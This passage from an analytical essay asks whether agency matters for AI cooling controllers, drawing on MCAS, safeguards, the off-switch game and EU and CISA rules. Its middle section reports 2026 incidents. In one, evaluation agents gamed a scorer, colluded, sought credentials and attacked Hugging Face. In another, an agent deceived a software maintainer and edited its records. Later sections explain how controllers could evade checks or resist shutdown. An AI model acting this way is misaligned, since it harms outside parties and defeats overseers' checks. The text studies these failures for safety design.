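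Recent results from real plants come from more conventional learned controllers. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, used RL policies on a working data-centre cooling system. They first tested each policy in a simulation updated with live readings, and experts checked the policies. The policies cut energy use by up to 4.09 per cent compared with conventional control, without breaching the data centre's service limits. The saving in the Frontier simulation was 13 per cent, but the two systems are too different to compare directly.

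As of October 2026, published evidence of a language model setting temperatures in a working plant is hard to find. Operators have reasons to adopt the technology slowly. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. They attribute the fall to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to inspect.

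### Will agents replace tools?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this caution will not last, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. If a trader takes up half the time, for example, a faster trading program can at most double the speed of the process. People can also make the result worse. Gwern writes that in chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, wins from around 2007 increasingly came from an opposing human's mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

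The other part is about intelligence. A system that can act may choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to consult, all of which can improve its answers. Gwern adds a simple argument that agents should never do worse:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except report its answer, which makes it equivalent to a tool.
2. Where acting does not help, it can therefore match the tool.
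3. Where acting helps, it can do better.

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. These conditions are harder to meet in a chiller plant than in a game, because the plant produces little data and some experiments on it have harmful consequences. The argument is also only about performance. An agent that performs as well as a tool may still cost more to supervise, and its mistakes may do more damage.

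Drexler would rely on task-focused services instead. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) argues that these services greatly reduce the value of agents that rewrite themselves, but that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably" even in a world of AI services.

Gwern and Drexler disagree less about cooling than it first appears, because Gwern uses "agent" broadly. He cites a list of uses for RL that includes data-centre cooling, and by his standard BCOOLER is an agent because it acts without a person approving each step. Google's experience supports him, since its operators found the 2016 recommendation system too much work. At one decision every five minutes, somebody would have to approve 288 sets of settings a day. But Google did not broaden the controller's aim when it removed human approval, and Yokogawa's column controller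 replaced manual valve-setting without taking on other work. So far, plants have adopted automatic control, as Gwern would expect, but have kept to the bounded tasks that Drexler recommends.

Other definitions of "agent" are much more demanding. An economic analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts a "Tool World" with an "Agent World", whose agents can do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. No plant controller described here comes close to meeting that description. AI companies are nevertheless trying to build more general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives user demand as a reason and also claims that systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. This does not happen in every system, since retraining BCOOLER improved its predictions without giving it new aims. The claim is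 better supported for language models that work for many steps on open-ended problems.

### Two incidents in 2026

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes AI agents as models connected to tools and designed to take many steps on their own. In July 2026, such agents acted far outside their assignments in two cyber-security evaluations. Neither incident involved controlling a plant.

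The larger one began at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated there with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

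Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the test, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they could produce the correct data without doing the task. But they inferred from a published paper about the test that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks, but they joined it anyway.

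Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists other reasons in a summary with the same title. Some agents hoped to find solutions to their particular tasks, while others sought shared infrastructure or login credentials. Seeking credentials is fairly close to the resource acquisition in Bostrom's thesis, since credentials are useful for many purposes and the agents wanted them as a means to something else. It also counts against Drexler's second premise, that instrumental goals would be no use for a bounded task. Each agent had a single test to pass, but nothing in that aim penalised involving other agents or other companies' computers. The narrow task did not limit the means an agent could use to complete it, as with the chess program that could use every accessible resource.

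The agents did not always maximise their own scores. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to produce information for the rest, including agents that expected the scoring program to disqualify them. Greenblatt also writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they put much effort into altering records to fool the scoring program.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the models that an engineering firm would normally use. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 long transcripts to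 AI agents that were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These fractions are not reliable rates, because most of the activity belonged to one sustained effort and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

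In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It responded to an unexpected refusal by looking for another way to the same end, as the woman did when her train didn't come. In CoinRun, by contrast, a simple rule about moving right and jumping could explain the policy's success.

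AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour. Its own choices contributed to it: AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

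### What these agents had that a chiller controller lacks

| | BCOOLER | Agents in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Twelve plant settings | Writing and running code, sending messages, using accounts |
| Information about its own evaluation | None among its 50 readings | A paper about the test, in OpenAI's case, and guesses about the scoring |
| New means to its end | New combinations of the same settings | Enlisting other agents, seeking credentials, deceiving people |

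The most obvious difference is that the agents could take a wider range of actions, but that does not explain everything. An ordinary script could also send messages and use accounts, but it would not look for another way in after a refusal. The agents had both broad access and enough general knowledge to work out how to use it. Their knowledge of the evaluation mattered for a similar reason. The OpenAI agents had a description of how someone might judge them, and they based much of what they did on that description, although part of it was wrong.

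A language model in BCOOLER's place would still have its general knowledge. If it could return only the same twelve settings, it would have few ways to use that knowledge outside the plant, and the main danger would be bad cooling of the kind that Li and colleagues observed. But an operator who regularly acts on a model's written advice gives the model another output, and that advice could cover anything the operator is able to do. In one of Naug and colleagues' examples, the commentator advised giving one group of servers less coolant and another more, and the expert reviewer praised the advice.

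## Which failures and safeguards depend on agency

A control system can do great harm without general knowledge, a long horizon or any way of contacting people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had none of these and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018 with 189 people on board, as DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa in March 2019, and the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) records 157 deaths.

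### A control law with a faulty sensor

A wing stalls if it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS was meant to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, it could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Leaving out the return movement once the angle had dropped, the rule was roughly

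$$
\text{command}=\begin{cases}\text{nose down by } g(\alpha,M) & \text{if } \alpha>\alpha^{*}(M)\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where $\alpha$ is the measured angle of attack, $M$ is the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, $\alpha^{*}$ is a threshold and $g$ is the size of the movement, at most 2.5°. The rule has much the same form as a thermostat's. MCAS did not compare alternatives or learn from experience.

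The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. The day before the crash, an engineer had replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21° too high. It showed a dangerously high angle in normal flight, so MCAS pushed the nose down.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The captain kept correcting, and could hold altitude as long as he kept the stabiliser setting above 5 units. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the setting from 5.4 to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and more nose-down movements followed. Eventually he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force while the aircraft continued to descend.

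MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose because of a faulty sensor, which might have seemed to someone in the cockpit like fighting the pilots. A thermostat with its sensor stuck at 50°F would likewise turn the furnace back on every time someone reset it. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches. MCAS then had no further effect, and they flew on to their destination. A goal-directed agent might have looked for another way to lower the nose after losing the motor.

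The human override therefore worked on one flight, but the next crew did not use it. KNKT gives several reasons. The manuals did not mention MCAS, a warning that the two sensors disagreed was not working, and the crew faced several other alarms at once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. It had also rated an unintended activation as "major" instead of "hazardous", so certification did not require the more rigorous analysis that could have identified the single sensor as a weakness.

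Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report on the second crash, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in 2022. As quoted by BAAA, an archive of air accidents, the report gives the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by wrong sensor data. According to FlightGlobal, the US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS contributed, but thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the crew could have recovered the aircraft. Neither explanation depends on MCAS having had a goal.

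### Failures with and without a goal

Bad sensor data was only part of the problem with MCAS. Its limits were too loose for a system that relied on one sensor, because during development Boeing had extended it to lower speeds and larger stabilizer movements. The pilots faced repeated activations that Boeing's simulator tests had not covered.

Bad readings, wrong limits and unfamiliar conditions can occur together in a chiller plant too. One of the constraints that Luo and colleagues had to give BCOOLER caps a temperature by a formula that combines measurements with values from the facility manager. It resembles a rule that lets the water run warmer in cool weather. With invented values, and leaving out an overall cap, the limit in °F might be

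$$
\text{limit}=3+\max\bigl(44,\;\min(50,\;50-0.3\,(T-60))\bigr)
$$

where $T$ is the outdoor temperature. On an 80°F day, the water may be no warmer than 47°F. If the outdoor sensor reads 70°F instead, the limit rises to 50°F. The controller could then satisfy its constraint perfectly and still supply water that was too warm.

Other failures, such as evading limits, resisting shutdown, or behaving differently during testing, usually involve a goal. These are harder to prevent because the system may adapt to the countermeasure. An agent that is blocked from one route may look for another, whereas a sensor does not start failing in new ways because a second sensor has been added.

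Behaviour alone may not show whether a failure came from a system pursuing a goal. MCAS undid the pilots' corrections without aiming to resist them. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because people had written software to recognise the tests. The company had a reason to cheat, which the software could serve without having a goal of its own.

### Five conditions that make agency matter

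Five features of a controller and its surroundings largely determine whether engineers need to plan for failures that involve a goal. These features are drawn from the earlier arguments and experiments, but nobody has validated them as a test.

The time span a controller's objective covers determines whether giving up some performance now to gain more control could improve its total score. An assessor would read the reward function, the discount factor and the look-ahead window, then check whether the company chooses between versions of the controller by results over a longer period, such as annual energy bills.

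To find out what the controller's actions can affect, an assessor would also list its outputs and permissions, then follow each output to the machines, programs and people that respond to it. The list may be incomplete. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warns that vendors may not reveal functions that make external connections. It advises operators to require an inventory of the software in a product, including any embedded AI.

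A controller can adapt to oversight only if it has some information about its overseers or about itself. For a small network, an assessor may be able to check this from the list of inputs alone. A fixed policy with no memory must choose its settings in the same way in a test and in normal operation if it receives exactly the same readings in both. But readings from a simulator may be smoother than those from a real plant, which could distinguish a test from normal operation. A language model's training text contains information about tests and overseers, so an assessor would have to change what the model is told about monitoring and compare its behaviour. Probes of its internal activity might also help.

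Through learning and memory, one run of a controller can affect later ones. The assessor would list everything an earlier run leaves for a later one, such as training records, notes, files and accounts. Deleting some of these, or stopping retraining, would show how much the controller's behaviour depends on them. These checks would have mattered in AISI's 2026 incident, where later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left.

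To test whether an aim persists in new contexts, the assessor would block the controller's usual means and see whether it reaches the same result another way. The test has to offer some means outside the assigned task, and should preferably run in a simulator.

| Condition | Thermostat | BCOOLER | Language-model agent with network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the objective reaches | Stored rule with no look-ahead | 15 minutes of energy use | Often the whole task, which may take days |
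| What the actions can affect | One furnace | Twelve kinds of plant setting, and indirectly the engineers who see the results | Other computers, accounts and people |
| Represents its overseers and itself | No | No direct information about them in the published account | Can describe both, though not always correctly |
| Learning or memory carries over | Last command only | Yes, through daily retraining | Yes, if it can read earlier notes, files or accounts |
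| Aim persists in new contexts | No | Only through new combinations of the same settings | Sometimes, as in the 2026 incidents |

The entries in the last column depend on the setup as well as the model. An operator could change them by removing the agent's network access and deleting its notes, without changing the model. BCOOLER's first two entries would also change if engineers lengthened its look-ahead window and let it order repairs, so an assessment made at installation could soon be out of date.

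The failures also differ in which of the conditions they require. Tampering with a meter does not require a long horizon. Behaving differently in a test requires some sign that a test is under way, but not necessarily any memory of earlier tests. Resisting shutdown because of its consequences requires an objective that includes what happens afterwards, a prediction that shutdown would make the result worse, and an action that can prevent shutdown.

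### Four safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's cooling system. Four of them show most clearly how the controller's ignorance contributes to safety: constraint checks, uncertainty filters, fallback to rules, and human override.

#### Constraint checks

BCOOLER searches only candidates that have already passed its limits on the settings, so these limits hold whatever the networks have learned. The constraints on future sensor readings are weaker because they depend on the networks' predictions. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates would damage the plant, and a filter based on those predictions misses one in a thousand of them. About ten harmful candidates would remain, and the search would choose one of them if it had the best score. A small error rate can therefore matter much more when the controller searches many candidates.

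The building-management system then checks the chosen action again. Suppose it also misses one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first filter. Even if BCOOLER proposed a harmful action at every step, the plant would carry out only about one in a thousand.

Now suppose that BCOOLER could predict the second check perfectly and preferred harmful candidates that would pass it. The expected number of such candidates is

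$$
10{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=0.01
$$

At about one step in a hundred, a harmful candidate would pass both checks. Modelling the second check would therefore make BCOOLER about ten times more likely to take a harmful action in this example, even though neither check had become less accurate. The second check relies partly on BCOOLER not modelling it.

In principle, BCOOLER could learn something about this check, because Luo and colleagues treat the building-management system as part of the environment that determines an action's effects. If the system regularly replaced certain settings with others, the networks could learn to predict the resulting energy use. This would usually be harmless, because proposing a setting that the system replaces gives no advantage over proposing the replacement directly. It would be a problem if the check let through some harmful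 settings that appeared to save energy.

#### Uncertainty filters

BCOOLER treats predictions as unreliable when its ten networks disagree. This protects against unfamiliar conditions as long as the networks make different errors. But all ten are trained on data from the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could lead them to make the same wrong prediction. A filter based on their disagreement would miss that error. Comparing two independent sensors would be more useful, as it would have been for MCAS.

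Nothing in BCOOLER's training rewards the networks for appearing confident. An agent that reported its own confidence might have a reason to exaggerate it if the agent could predict that low confidence would stop its preferred action. An uncertainty filter is therefore safer when a separate program calculates the uncertainty, or when the system that produces the estimate has no information about how people will use it.

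#### Fallback to rules

When BCOOLER breaks a constraint by too much, the rule-based program takes over. This fallback does not require BCOOLER's cooperation, but the breach has to be detected. A controller that modelled this trigger and had a long horizon would have a reason to avoid breaches, which is mostly what its engineers want. It would also have a reason to keep breaches from being recorded, perhaps by favouring conditions in which a faulty sensor read low.

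Whether or not the controller is an agent, the fallback has to be good enough to run the plant. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually.

#### Human override

An override needs a person who notices the problem, understands it and has time to act. In a chiller plant, operators have five minutes between decisions, which is more time than the pilots had, but they can still miss a slow fault. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

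BCOOLER has no reason to interfere with an override switch and no output that could disable one, so the switch only needs to work and be controlled by the right people. An agent that could edit records or write to the operators might prevent them from noticing that they should use the switch. Its designers would have to consider what its objective gives it reason to do, as well as make the switch reliable.

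### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when a machine that understands its off-switch has an incentive to let a person use it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about $U$, which the person knows.

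If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's three options have the expected values

$$
\text{act: } E[U]\qquad \text{switch off: } 0\qquad \text{wait: } E[\max(U,0)]
$$

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. If the robot is sure of $U$, though, waiting has no advantage over choosing the better of those two itself.

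Suppose that an action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and that the robot thinks it is good with probability $p$. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is better than acting as long as

$$
e<\frac{20(1-p)}{10p+20(1-p)}
$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which acting is better |
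|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If the robot is 70 per cent confident, it should defer even to an operator who is often wrong, but if its confidence rises to 99 per cent, it should defer only to one who is almost never wrong.

The main objection to this approach is that the robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes more confident, even if it is wrong. Carey (2018) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the robot's model of what people want can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A robot that had ruled out the correct account of those wishes could treat an attempt to stop it as the person's mistake and keep running when people most needed to shut it down.

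BCOOLER does not choose whether to allow a shutdown. The plant can return to the rule-based program whatever BCOOLER predicts. BCOOLER's uncertainty also differs from the uncertainty in the off-switch game, because it concerns what the plant will do and not what the operators want. Making BCOOLER more confident would affect which settings it chose, but not whether the operators could turn it off. The off-switch game matters for a system that can predict an override and influence whether it happens.

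### What official guidance and law require

Nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA, issued the guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems, including building-management systems, that monitor or control physical equipment. It is voluntary and intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

CISA's guidance concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but CISA says it may also apply to simpler automation. It advises operators to test a system away from the working plant first, log its inputs and outputs, monitor it for declining accuracy and keep a way to bypass it. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decisions. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Its reason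 is that they are unreliable and can invent information, not that they might pursue goals.

This guidance defines AI agents as programs that process data, make decisions and start actions autonomously. That definition is broad enough to include BCOOLER, and no requirement depends on whether a system has goals of its own. Some of the advice would still help contain a goal-directed agent. For example, CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's network for analysis without giving the AI system lasting access to it. This is meant to keep out attackers, but it would also limit what an agent could affect.

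The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Their examples include water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. A program that only saved energy in a data centre's cooling plant might therefore fall outside the category. However, the Act's general definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure would endanger people or property, so the program's classification could depend on what the cooling protects.

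The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, robustness against faults, and human oversight with a way to stop the system safely. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its future inputs. That requirement is relevant to daily retraining whether or not the controller is an agent.

These duties are not yet in force for critical infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

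The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives", but neither determines whether a controller is high-risk. Autonomy matters more in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. The recitals also mention loss of control and models that copy themselves. If a company connected such a model to a chiller plant, the model's developer would be mainly responsible for addressing these concerns. The high-risk duties would still depend on whether the resulting system served as a safety component.
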